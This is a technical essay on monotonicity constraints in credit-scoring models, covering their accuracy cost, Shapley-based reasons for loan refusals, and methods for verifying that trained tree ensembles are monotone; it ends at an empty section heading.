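Wang and colleagues also compared XGBoost with and without constraints in repeated cross-validation. The constraints improved the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by about 8 percent and the AUC by about 3 percent. If the 8 percent also applied to the held-back loans, the unconstrained model would have scored about 0.405, slightly below the scorecard. They suspect that the constraints reduce the influence of noise, which is plausible because the systems that categorise the transactions are only about 80 percent accurate. But they don't describe how they tuned the two versions, and constraints look better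 when the unconstrained model overfits. They also report no test on later loans. Intuit's staff had a commercial interest in the project because the company uses the model for its own lending, though they weren't advertising a modelling product in the paper.

The credit bureau Equifax sells NeuroDecision, a neural network with monotonicity constraints. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, all from Equifax, write that unconstrained networks did worse than NeuroDecision in every out-of-time test they had conducted. They argue that this is because an unconstrained network fits noise in the historical data, and the economy has often changed by the time the model is used. The explanation is reasonable, but they don't report the number of tests or the size of the differences.

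On a European lender's personal loans, the same authors found a Gini coefficient of 0.424 for unconstrained XGBoost and 0.421 for NeuroDecision. The loss in AUC is about 0.2 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect, because XGBoost had 80 inputs and NeuroDecision had 30.

A better test comes from Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies try out financial technology under official supervision. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) reports results on consumer loans from Sabadell, a large Spanish bank, with the Bank of Spain supervising. On later loans, the models improved on logistic regression by these amounts:

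| Model | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Neural network | 1.9% | 2.0% (NeuroDecision) |

The constraint lowered XGBoost's score by about 0.9 points and raised the neural network's by 0.1. These results give little support to a general claim that constrained models hold up better over time. The presentation does not name the performance measure or give uncertainty intervals, so the neural network's score may not have improved at all. Equifax also says that NeuroDecision reduced refusals by 25 percent while keeping risk within the bank's limits, but it gives no such figure for the unconstrained models, so this does not show how the constraint affected applicants.

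### Economic shocks

None of these studies compares constrained with unconstrained boosted trees through a recession. Koklev's Lending Club test covers later loans, but the American economy was growing in 2017 and 2018. In theory, a recession could favour either model. A dip in predicted risk that the unconstrained model learned from a few lucky borrowers is unlikely to persist in a recession, but a real exception to the constraint might.

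Tan tested monotone models in a crisis by training them on Fannie Mae mortgages issued through 2005 and testing them on mortgages issued from 2007 to 2009. The default rate was 1.3 percent for loans from 2004 and 9.8 percent for loans from 2007. Tan first added three learned features to a monotone XGBoost model. The features seemed either to help or to hurt, depending on the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. All four 95 percent intervals for the effect excluded zero, but not all had the same sign. Without the new features, the model's AUC varied by 0.014 between seeds.

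This is a reason for caution about intervals like Koklev's, which resample the test cases but keep the same two trained models, and so leave out the variation from retraining. That variation may be small in a stable period, but in a crisis it can exceed any AUC difference expected from the constraints.

### A protocol for a lender's own data

A team can measure its own cost with the following steps:

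1. Before training, write down the inputs, the directions, the measures and the largest loss that the lender would accept.
2. Split the loans by date. Train on the oldest, use a middle period for tuning and recalibration, and keep the newest for the final test. If the records include a downturn, run a separate test on it with models trained only on earlier loans.
3. Give the constrained and unconstrained models the same tuning budget, and let each keep its own best settings. Score the current scorecard on the same test loans.
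4. Train both models with several random seeds and report the spread.
5. Measure ranking with the AUC, and use the Brier score and the observed default rates in each PD band to check the probabilities. Then recalibrate both models in the same way on the middle period and compare the Brier scores again. A gap that disappears was a calibration problem; one that remains means that the constrained model separates borrowers less well.
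6. Compute paired intervals by resampling the test loans, and report the number of defaulters as well as the number of loans.
7. Apply the lender's actual cut-off. Count the applicants whose decision changes in each direction, and compare default rates and losses in the two groups.
8. Remove one constraint at a time, retrain, and record the change for each input on the middle period.

The last step shows which constraints reduce accuracy, but if two inputs carry the same information, such as a ratio and its reciprocal, the team should remove their constraints together. With 41 constraints, about one would appear to cause a significant loss of accuracy by chance, even if all of them were harmless. If removing a constraint improves accuracy a lot, the team should therefore compare predicted and observed default rates across the range of that input. If the predictions are wrong only at one end,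 as with unused credit cards, adding a separate yes-or-no input may recover the accuracy while keeping the constraint.

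## Giving reasons for a refusal

A lender has to turn a refused applicant's score into a short list of reasons, whatever model it uses. With a scorecard, this takes one subtraction of points per input. For a boosted model, which has no points, the lender can divide the score among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory. If the model is monotone and the lender compares each applicant with a fixed reference applicant, a constrained input can count against someone only when their value is worse than the reference's. With an unconstrained model, the same calculation may lead the lender to cite high utilization to someone whose predicted risk would rise if they lowered it.

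### Points below maximum

The traditional scorecard method is called "points below maximum". For each input, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from the maximum for that input, then reports the inputs with the largest gaps as the reasons for refusal. McBurnett and colleagues call this an industry standard. For a logistic regression, they multiply the input's coefficient by the distance between the applicant's value and the best value.

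The refused applicant in the earlier example has 20 points for credit utilization and 30 for the age of the oldest account. If the maximums are 60 and 75, the applicant is 40 and 45 points short, so account age comes first. Utilization came first in the comparison with applicants who barely passed, because those applicants were themselves 35 points below the maximum for account age. Ranking inputs by points below the maximum favours those with a wide range of points, on which nearly everyone falls short. Neither of the comparisons the CFPB names uses the maximum, so a lender that uses this method has to show that its results are substantially similar.

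### Dividing a score that has no points

Utilization and delinquency interact in this made-up model, which gives the log-odds of default:

| | Good delinquency record | Bad delinquency record |
|---|---|---|
| Good utilization | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Bad utilization | −2.2 | −0.9 |

The refused applicant has bad values on both inputs and a PD of 28.9 percent. The reference applicant has good values on both and a PD of 4.7 percent. Their log-odds differ by 2.1, and the lender has to divide this difference between the two inputs.

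Changing the reference applicant's utilization first raises the log-odds by 0.8. Changing it after the delinquency record adds only 0.6. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value for utilization is the average, 0.7. Delinquency adds 1.5 when it is changed first and 1.3 when it is changed second, so its Shapley value is 1.4. The two contributions add up to the gap of 2.1, and delinquency is the main reason for the refusal.

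With n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. In baseline Shapley, the version used above, every input outside S takes the reference applicant's value.

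In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo derive this method for credit refusals, starting from the two-input case. If a model is a plain sum with one term per input, the order in which the inputs are changed makes no difference, and each input's contribution is the difference between the two applicants' terms. Baseline Shapley then gives the same answer as subtracting points on a scorecard. The exact calculation needs 2ⁿ model evaluations for n inputs, or about a million for 20, which Nair and colleagues still consider manageable.

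### When lowering utilization raises the risk

If an applicant with good utilization and a bad delinquency record had log-odds of −0.7 instead of −1.5, and the rest of the table stayed the same, utilization would still add 0.8 when it comes first. When it comes second, it would lower the log-odds from −0.7 to −0.9, a change of −0.2. Its Shapley value would be the average of the two changes, +0.3. Delinquency's would be 1.8, and the total would still be 2.1.

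The arithmetic is correct, and a notice based on it would list utilization as the second reason. But if this applicant paid down the cards and nothing else changed, the log-odds would rise from −0.9 to −0.7 and the PD from 28.9 to 33.2 percent. The +0.8 comes from comparing people with clean delinquency records, and this applicant does not have one.

An increasing constraint makes this impossible. Each term in the formula for input j has the form

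f(xⱼ, z) − f(rⱼ, z)

where xⱼ is the applicant's value, rⱼ is the reference's, and z is a mixture of the two applicants' other values. The mixture is the same on both sides of the minus sign. If xⱼ is at least rⱼ, monotonicity makes every term zero or positive, and so is their weighted average. If xⱼ is at most rⱼ, every term is zero or negative. A positive contribution therefore proves that the applicant's value is higher than the reference's, and a reason code such as "too many recent delinquencies" has the right direction.

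If xⱼ rises while the reference and the other inputs stay the same, no term in its contribution can fall, so the contribution can't fall either. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property demand monotonicity. They prove, under minor technical conditions, that baseline Shapley is the only method that has this property and also meets four other requirements: it gives unused inputs a contribution of zero, treats interchangeable inputs alike, doesn't depend on units of measurement, and, when a model is a sum of other models, gives each input the sum of its contributions in those models. The last requirement lets a program compute the contributions for boosted trees one tree at a time.

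Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, proves results for monotone models about both the sign of an input's Shapley contribution and the direction it moves when the input changes. *Explaining Risks* (2025) restates the result about signs for financial models. The converses don't hold, so contributions can behave as expected even when the model isn't monotone. Chen trained an unconstrained neural network on the Give Me Some Credit data and took a borrower with five late payments of various lengths. Adding one more payment that was 30–59 days late lowered the predicted PD by 1.5 percentage points, but the Shapley contribution of that input went up, so someone who looked only at the contributions would have missed the problem. Chen concludes that it is better to start with a monotone model.

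Monotonicity determines the direction of a contribution but not its size. In another of Chen's examples, the risk is ln(1 + 10a + 9b), where a counts payments more than two months late and b counts payments one to two months late. For a borrower with a = 4 and b = 1, the contributions are about 2.7 and 1.3. The payment one to two months late therefore contributes nearly twice as much as each payment more than two months late, which Chen considers seriously misleading. This matters less for a refusal notice, because the lender ranks the totals and would still list the more serious delinquencies first. For this example Chen prefers integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the applicant, but a sum of trees has no useful slope.

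### Choosing the reference applicant

The proof works for any reference, so it does not help the lender choose one. Nair and colleagues discuss several options. The lender can use values close to the best for every input, which corresponds to points below maximum, or more ordinary values such as medians. It can also use the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. That point shows the smallest change sufficient for approval, but it differs between applicants and changes whenever the lender re-estimates the model.

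Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the reference the applicant's own values for anything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those inputs then get a contribution of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on. This could be useful in a conversation with a customer, but it is risky in an American refusal notice, where a lender may not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it.

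Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group matters. They simulated credit-bureau records, trained a boosted model and refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, and averaged the contributions. This is close to the CFPB's comparison with people at or slightly above the passing score. When they chose the 50 who most resembled the refused applicant instead of 50 at random, the leading reason changed for 32 percent of refusals. Errors in the model mattered much less. With the same comparison group, the trained model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93 percent of refusals.

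One applicant, chosen to show how far the results can diverge, had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000.

| | Random near-passers | Most similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| References' average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| References with any delinquency | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
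| Total gap, all inputs | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Compared with typical applicants near the pass mark, the applicant has ordinary utilization and a bad payment record. Compared only with those who have similar payment records, the applicant stands out for utilization instead. Both answers are arithmetically correct, and a monotonicity constraint would not help the lender choose between them. Choosing the reference group case by case would be hard to defend, so a lender should set one rule for all refusals and record why it chose that rule.

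The same applicant shows how an unconstrained model can produce a misleading reason code. Their oldest account was 294 months old, against an average of 81 months among the random near-passers, yet the age of their file added 0.40 to the gap. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that young files are safer when utilization is high. The contribution accurately reflects the model, but an applicant who read "length of credit history" in a notice would assume that theirs was too short. With a decreasing constraint on file age, file age could not add to the gap in any comparison with a younger file.

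Averaging over many references weakens the guarantee slightly. Suppose an applicant's utilization is 50 percent, and half the references are at 40 percent and half at 90. The model's log-odds rise by 0.4 between 40 and 50 percent and then stay level. Utilization contributes +0.4 relative to the references at 40 percent and nothing relative to those at 90, so its average contribution is +0.2. But the applicant's utilization is below the references' average of 65 percent, so a notice that called it "above average" would be wrong. The average contribution still can't fall when utilization rises, because the contribution relative to each reference can't fall.

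### Related inputs

Baseline Shapley evaluates the model on inputs that combine the applicant's values with those of a reference person, and some of these combinations are impossible. For example, if the balance comes from the applicant but the credit limit and utilization come from the reference, utilization no longer equals balance divided by limit. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace all three together and compute one contribution for the group. Nair and colleagues do the same with highly correlated inputs, because a model is unreliable where it had no training data.

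Grouping inputs also changes the list of reasons. In Nair and colleagues' simulated credit-card data, a monotone neural network gave one applicant a PD of 86 percent, against 1.6 percent for the reference. When the inputs were treated separately, the four largest contributions to the gap were the number of accounts 30 days late (31 percent), the amount past due (29 percent), credit age (26 percent) and another count of late accounts (17 percent). A notice with these four reasons would have mentioned late payments three times. When the inputs were grouped, late payments accounted for 76 percent of the gap and credit age for 30 percent, with small negative contributions bringing the total to 100.

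A lender can't get the group's figure by adding up the separate contributions. For the late payments above, these add up to 4.55 in log-odds, but the group's own value is 4.48. The difference is small here but can be larger. A grouped result is also less specific. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a large contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, and the lender must still find the right wording.

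The guarantee about signs also holds for a group of inputs if every input in the group has a monotonicity constraint and the applicant is no better than the reference on any of them. If the applicant has more late accounts than the reference but a smaller amount past due, the group's contribution can have either sign.

### Population averages and conditional averages

SHAP is a family of methods that apply the Shapley formula to a model's prediction. They differ in what they substitute for the inputs outside S:

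- **A fixed baseline.** The missing inputs take the values of one reference applicant.
- **The population.** The program fills in the missing inputs from a randomly drawn person, whatever the known inputs are, and averages the model's output over many draws.
- **Conditional on the known inputs.** The program averages only over people who match the applicant on the inputs in S.

Suppose half of all applicants in the original, monotone example are good on both inputs, 30 percent are bad on both, and 10 percent are bad on each input alone. For the applicant who is bad on both, the three versions give:

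| | Starting point | Utilization | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, good on both | −3.00 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Population | −2.14 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Conditional | −2.14 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The contributions in the lower two rows are smaller because the starting point is the average applicant. The conditional version moves some of delinquency's share to utilization. Forty percent of all applicants have a bad delinquency record, but 75 percent of those with bad utilization do. Learning that utilization is bad therefore raises the expected log-odds partly because it makes a bad delinquency record more likely.

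There is a good case for the conditional version. It never runs the model on combinations of inputs that no real person could have, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the standard form. The main difficulty is estimating how the missing inputs are distributed for every possible set of known ones. A refusal notice also has to be true to the model. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) repeats the common summary that the population version is true to the model and the conditional version is true to the data.

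In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is 100x + y, which is increasing in both inputs. Three kinds of people are equally common: those with x = 1 and y = 1, x = 1 and y = 0, and x = 0 and y = 1. For someone with x = 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers the conditional contribution of y from +16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1 in these data, so a low y goes with a high output. A reader of the explanation could easily conclude that the model is not monotone.

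The conditional version can also assign a contribution to an input that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to medical data in which seven of the ten inputs had a coefficient of zero. The conditional version gave all seven a non-zero contribution, while baseline Shapley gave them none. In a lending model, this could result in a notice that lists a factor the lender never scored, which Regulation B forbids.

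Sudjianto and Burakov use conditional averages for a different purpose, to measure how much an applicant's revolving-credit data add once an analyst knows the rest of the file. If those data raise the estimated PD from 10 to 20 percent, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, an increase of 0.81 in log-odds. This helps an analyst understand the applicant, but Sudjianto and Burakov state plainly that it is not an adverse action reason.

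### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values quickly for trees and has two forms. The interventional form averages over a background sample of people, so it estimates the population version. The path-dependent form needs no background sample. When it reaches a split on a missing input, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way.

The inventors of the path-dependent form meant it to approximate conditional values. According to *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022), its weights are correct only if the inputs used for splitting are independent of the others. Filom and colleagues, who work at the lender Discover, found that the results also depend on how the tree is arranged. They constructed two trees that give identical outputs for every set of input values but split in a different order. The input that the path-dependent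 form ranked highest differed between the two trees for at least 27 percent of the data points. A training program could have produced either tree, since their first splits were almost equally good.

Even a monotone tree can get contributions with the wrong sign, as a made-up example shows. The tree's outputs are:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Lower income | +0.6 | +0.8 |

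High debt adds 0.2 at either income. Suppose half of the borrowers have low debt, and 90 percent of these have lower incomes, while 90 percent of those with high debt have higher incomes, perhaps because they have mortgages. For an applicant with a higher income, debt contributes:

| | Applicant has low debt | Applicant has high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on debt first | +0.22 | −0.22 |
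| Path-dependent, tree splits on income first | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Population version, either tree | −0.10 | +0.10 |

If the tree splits on debt first, the program's estimate of the effect of high debt includes the effect of the higher incomes that go with it. As a result, the program counts low debt against an applicant and high debt in their favour.

XGBoost's midpoint rule happens to exclude this tree, since one low-debt leaf (+0.6) is higher than one high-debt leaf (−0.8). The rule keeps the two sides of a split in order, so no weighting of the leaves can reverse them. The path-dependent contribution of a constrained input therefore moves in the required direction, although its size still depends on the order of the splits. LightGBM's advanced method can produce trees like this one, and CatBoost's symmetric trees may also take this form.

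A lender avoids the problem by choosing the interventional form, which depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. The SHAP software controls this with the `feature_perturbation` setting. To explain refusals, the lender also has to supply a suitable background sample, such as applicants who narrowly passed.

### Equifax's experiments

McBurnett and colleagues, whose employer sells the constrained network NeuroDecision, argue most strongly for constraints. They first tested whether a simple proxy model, a logistic regression on the same inputs, could explain the network. NeuroDecision used 30 inputs from American credit files to predict whether a consumer would fall at least 120 days behind on any loan within two years. For each consumer, they ranked the inputs by points lost in each model and compared the leading reasons. Those reasons differed between the two models for 95 percent of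 consumers.

This measure is strict, because it counts two lists as different even if only the third and fourth reasons are swapped. The figure therefore doesn't show how many consumers would have received a different main reason. Some discrepancies were serious, though, such as the case of one consumer whose two lists had no reason in common. The proxy also gave scores from 348 to 563 to consumers whom the network scored at 400.

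The result is a good argument against explaining one model with another, but it has little bearing on monotonicity. A logistic regression with one coefficient per input is also monotone in every input, although here one coefficient had the wrong sign. Two monotone models can evidently give different reasons for nearly everyone.

McBurnett and colleagues did compare constrained and unconstrained networks, training both on 200,000 consumers to predict serious arrears on subprime car loans from the same 56 inputs. When reasons were chosen by points below maximum, 99.79 percent of the unconstrained network's reasons differed in order or content from those of NeuroDecision, the constrained network. They treat NeuroDecision as the standard, so they count every difference against the unconstrained network. They did not report how often two separately trained constrained networks would disagree,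 and with 56 inputs that figure might also be high.

The individual cases from McBurnett and colleagues are more persuasive. In the unconstrained network, a larger amount past due raised the credit score. SHAP, with a baseline of best values, gave one consumer's leading reason as the share of instalment debt still outstanding, which was 98 percent, even though a larger share improved the score in that network. McBurnett and colleagues call such explanations "nonsensical", which is a fair description.

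They also applied SHAP to an unconstrained XGBoost model of personal loans in Europe. An imaginary applicant with the best value on every input scored 964, but some real consumers with worse values scored higher. A model constrained to follow the expected directions could not score anyone above that applicant, so even one higher score proves that this model violates those directions. One of these consumers gained points for having a high loan payment relative to income. McBurnett and colleagues do not say how many consumers were affected in either experiment, which a lender would need to know to judge the scale of the problem.

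### FinRegLab's tests

The nonprofit research group FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, tested explanation tools on several tasks, including preparing disclosures to individual consumers, and reached a milder conclusion. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that some tools gave reliable information about important aspects of a model's behaviour, but that no tool was best for every task. The lender has to match the tool to the model and the purpose.

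Seven technology companies, several of which sell software for building or explaining models, took part in these tests, and JPMorgan Chase was among the funders. FinRegLab says its analysis is independent. It leaves open whether lenders do better with explanation tools or with constraints built into the model, and asks for more research.

The findings are compatible with Equifax's, because Equifax's complaint is about the network, not the tool used to explain it. A good tool can show quite reliably that a network scores people more favourably for being behind on their payments. McBurnett and colleagues write that what matters is how a lender builds the model, not how the lender explains it, but their proxy experiment shows that a well-built model can still get a bad explanation.

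Nair and colleagues also argue that monotonicity should be a general requirement for credit models, because otherwise the reasons for a refusal will not be reasonable. Their case study does not test this, because they computed reasons for their monotone network but not for the unconstrained one they also trained. They object to tree models, even monotone ones, because a tree's output jumps at each threshold. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a threshold can therefore get clearly different PDs, and no reason will sound convincing. They accept that the jumps may be small in a model with many trees.

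### Accurate reasons without a constraint

A lender with an unconstrained model can reply that the law requires the actual reasons, even if they confuse the applicant. In the altered two-input example, the model used utilization, which added to the gap between the applicant and the reference. A notice that lists "credit utilization" without stating a direction is therefore accurate. If the unusual pattern in the data is real, a constraint would make the reason easier to understand but the score less accurate.

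This is a respectable argument, and nothing in Regulation B rules it out. Its weak point is the word "accurate", which has several meanings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests of an explanation's faithfulness to a model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, comprehensiveness, removes the stated reasons and measures how far the score changes. Another, sufficiency, keeps only the stated reasons and measures how much of the score remains.

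Both tests are easy to adapt to the two-input example by replacing whatever is missing with the reference's value. Suppose the stated reason is utilization:

| | Log-odds with utilization improved | Log-odds with only utilization bad |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone model | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Altered model | −0.7 | −2.2 |

The applicant's log-odds are −0.9 and the reference's are −3.0. In the monotone model, improving utilization lowers the risk and worsening it raises the risk, so both tests support the stated reason. In the altered model, improving utilization raises the risk, and the tests give contradictory results. A monotonicity constraint prevents such contradictions about the direction of an input's effect when the applicant is worse than the reference on that input, but the tests can still differ on which reason is most important.

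Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts reflect choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, and that settling them requires looking at what the explanation is for. They apply this argument to a procedure that an American bank proposed for ranking possible notices of a fixed length by their average baseline Shapley contribution. They conclude that the rules and purposes of refusal notices justify only some of the procedure's choices.

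A lender that keeps an unconstrained model can catch the worst cases by checking each stated reason before it sends a notice. It replaces the applicant's value with the reference's, one reason at a time, and confirms that the predicted risk falls. With four reasons, this takes four more evaluations of the model. If the risk rises, the lender can't just drop the reason, because it may be a principal one. It can instead remove any wording that implies a direction and have someone review the case. Before deciding whether to add a constraint, the lender can run the same check on past refusals to find out how often its model produces reasons that fail it.

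## Checking whether a trained model is monotone

A validator can prove that a constrained boosted model is monotone by comparing pairs of leaves within each tree. The check needs only the finished model file, so it also catches faults caused by software bugs or later changes to the leaf values. Plots and random tests are weaker because they can find violations but can't rule them out. If the lender trained the model without constraints, a proof may require a much harder search.

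### Plots

A partial-dependence curve shows the average prediction as one input varies. To draw it, the validator sets every sampled applicant's debt-to-income ratio to 20 percent, leaves the rest of each file alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for other ratios. If zᵢ stands for the other inputs of applicant i, the height of the curve at ratio t is

(1/n) Σᵢ f(t, zᵢ).

Suppose a one-unit rise in the input adds 2 to the log-odds of half the sample and subtracts 1 from the log-odds of the other half. The average curve then rises by 0.5 per unit and looks correct, although the model violates the constraint for half the sample. But any fall in the average curve proves that the model violates the constraint for someone, because an average of increasing curves can't fall.

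Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves avoid this averaging by showing each applicant separately. An evenly spaced grid can miss a narrow dip between two points, but a tree model's output is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so the validator can draw each curve exactly by evaluating the model once in every interval. With 100 thresholds and 50,000 applicants, this takes about five million predictions. It shows whether the model is monotone in that one input for those 50,000 people, but the next applicant may have a combination of inputs that none of them had.

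A plot of 50,000 overlapping curves is unreadable, so it is better to compute the largest fall in each curve and look at the worst cases. *Talking Trees* (2025) summarizes the curves in an index that equals +1 if every row of the data satisfies the constraint. The language model GPT-5 generated some of the trees in that study. The constraints appeared only in its prompt and no training rule enforced them, so the trees had to be checked afterwards. The index counts any decrease as a violation, however small, so a lender should also report the size of the decreases.

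Plots are often enough to show that a model is not monotone. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. When Kumar varied the shaking at 120 sample sites, XGBoost models without constraints broke this rule at every site, while constrained models did not break it at any.

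A SHAP dependence plot has one point per applicant, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP contribution on the vertical axis. The plot did show the fault in Kumar's unconstrained model, where the average contribution of shaking dropped sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity). But neighbouring points belong to different cases, whose other inputs also differ. The points can slope downwards in places even if the model is monotone, and they can rise even if the model isn't monotone. In the network that Chen (2023) trained, for example, an extra late payment lowered the PD but raised that input's contribution.

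### Random tests and directed search

A random test takes an application, raises one constrained input and checks that the predicted risk has not fallen. One failure is a counterexample and ends the matter. A long run of successes is harder to interpret. If one random pair in 100,000 violates the rule, the chance that 100,000 independent tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%.

A validator who tests about 300,000 randomly drawn pairs without finding a violation can say, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one pair in 100,000 breaks monotonicity. This applies only to pairs drawn in the same way. Basing the pairs on past applicants shows how often similar applicants would encounter a violation, while drawing them evenly from the whole input range tests unusual combinations more thoroughly.

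More tests don't help if the violations lie between the tested points. Kumar also checked a rule that the model should predict no sliding at sites more than 2.5 km from a riverbank or other free edge when shaking is weak. Testing a grid with 200 values for each of the four inputs (1.6 billion points) took 184 seconds and found no violation. A solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations all lay at distances between 2.500 and 2.505 km, a range narrower than one grid step.

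Directed search uses what the tester has learned about the model to choose the next test. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, developed a version that works even when the tester can't see inside the model:

1. Ask the model for predictions on many inputs, most of them random.
2. Train a single decision tree to imitate those predictions.
3. Have a solver find pairs of inputs on which the tree breaks the rule.
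4. Vary these pairs to obtain more candidates, and try them all on the real model.
5. If none is a real counterexample, add the real model's answers to the training data and build a better tree.

They tried directed search on 90 models, made by training nine algorithms on each of ten datasets, and compared it with two kinds of random testing. Adaptive random testing spreads the test pairs out by choosing each new one far from those already tried. Property-based testing uses a standard software tool to generate cases that might break a stated rule. Directed search found violations in 68 models, adaptive random testing in 58 and property-based testing in 42. Directed search was also faster on every model. It missed violations in nine models where at least one other method found them. All nine were trained on one of two datasets on which the models predicted poorly.

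Ten of the 90 models came from LightGBM with monotonicity constraints. Directed search found counterexamples in two of them that both random methods missed. Sharma and Wehrheim do not identify the cause. It may be that these models predicted more than two outcomes, a case in which constraints on the scores do not guarantee monotonicity. LightGBM's developers have since changed the constraint code, so current versions may behave differently, but a validator should still not accept the training setting as proof that a model is monotone.

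The method can't prove monotonicity either. Even if the solver finds no violation in the imitation tree, the real model may have one where the two differ. For a purchased model whose vendor won't release the trees, plots and tests of this kind are the best checks available to a lender.

### Comparing leaves

A validator with access to the trees can use the fact that a sum of monotone trees is monotone. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which applies the same principle to predicting how well chemicals dissolve, states that the learning rates must not be negative. A negative rate would turn an increasing tree into a decreasing one.

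Each leaf of a tree covers a range of values for every input. Two leaves need comparing if and only if their ranges overlap on every input except debt, since two applicants who differ only in debt could then reach one leaf each. The debt ranges of these leaves can't overlap, because an applicant reaches only one leaf per tree. One leaf therefore covers higher debt than the other, and under an increasing constraint its value must be at least as large.

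The earlier example tree, before clipping, had two low-debt leaves and one high-debt leaf:

| Pair of leaves | Same income possible? | Change as debt rises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt with higher income, high debt | Yes | −0.9 to +0.2 | Allowed |
| Low debt with lower income, high debt | Yes | +0.3 to +0.2 | Counterexample |
| The two low-debt leaves | No | None | No comparison needed |

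This tree passes H2O's check, which compares parents with their children, but comparing the leaves with each other reveals the fault. A tree with 64 leaves has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 pairs of leaves, so a model with 500 such trees has about a million. A short program can compare them all and check every constrained input in the same pass.

Kumar used a general-purpose solver for the same tree-by-tree argument. The solver took 0.6 seconds to prove that a constrained XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 5 was monotone. Checking the whole model at once gave the same answer but took 480 seconds. The model had only four inputs, so these times don't transfer directly to a credit model with dozens, but the number of leaf pairs doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

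Missing values need separate treatment. Two leaves overlap on income if some income value can lead to both, or if both accept a missing income. The proof for debt covers only applicants whose debt is recorded. The validator can add a rule for missing values, for example that leaving debt blank must never reduce the predicted risk, but an ordinary monotonicity constraint does not enforce such a rule.

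XGBoost stores thresholds as 32-bit numbers, so Kumar converted the thresholds and inputs to that format before giving them to the solver. Otherwise, a value very close to a threshold could follow a different branch in the check than in the real model. The validator should also run each counterexample through the production model, as Kumar did.

The result is a certificate that anyone with the model file can check by repeating the comparison, without the training data or code. The record should identify the exact file, list the constrained inputs and their directions, and describe how missing values are treated. It should also include any calculation between the trees and the final PD, such as a recalibration, because the proof covers only the trees.

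### When single trees fail the check

A model can be monotone even if some of its trees are not. Suppose one tree subtracts 0.1 from the log-odds when the debt ratio passes 40 percent, and another adds 0.3 at the same point. The first tree fails the check, but together the two trees raise the log-odds by 0.2. When a tree fails, the validator must therefore examine the whole model. This is usually necessary when a lender has trained the model without constraints, updated the leaf values on new data, or added constrained trees to an older model.

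If the second tree's threshold were 42 percent instead, the model would not be monotone, because someone at 41 percent would have a lower risk than someone at 39 percent. The general rule follows from the step shape of the output. As debt rises, the prediction changes only at a threshold, and only the trees that split on debt at that threshold contribute to the change. The model is increasing in debt if and only if, for every threshold t and every combination z of the other inputs,

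Σₖ [Tₖ(t⁺, z) − Tₖ(t⁻, z)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the trees that use t, and t⁺ and t⁻ are values just above and just below it.

Some failures are easy to confirm. If only one tree uses a threshold and that tree's output falls as the input crosses it, no other tree can compensate, so the whole model has a counterexample. But histogram-based training takes its thresholds from a fixed list, and many trees may use the same threshold. The validator then has to check whether any combination of the other inputs makes the trees' combined change at that threshold negative.

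A model with many trees has too many path combinations to check them all. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) puts the number at 2^(dB) for B trees of depth d, which is 2^3,000 for 500 trees of depth 6. Many of these combinations are impossible, because one tree may require an income below $30,000 while another requires more than $50,000. The paper's verifier, VoTE, saves time by discarding them, but a large model can still have too many left to check.

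### Why the general search is hard

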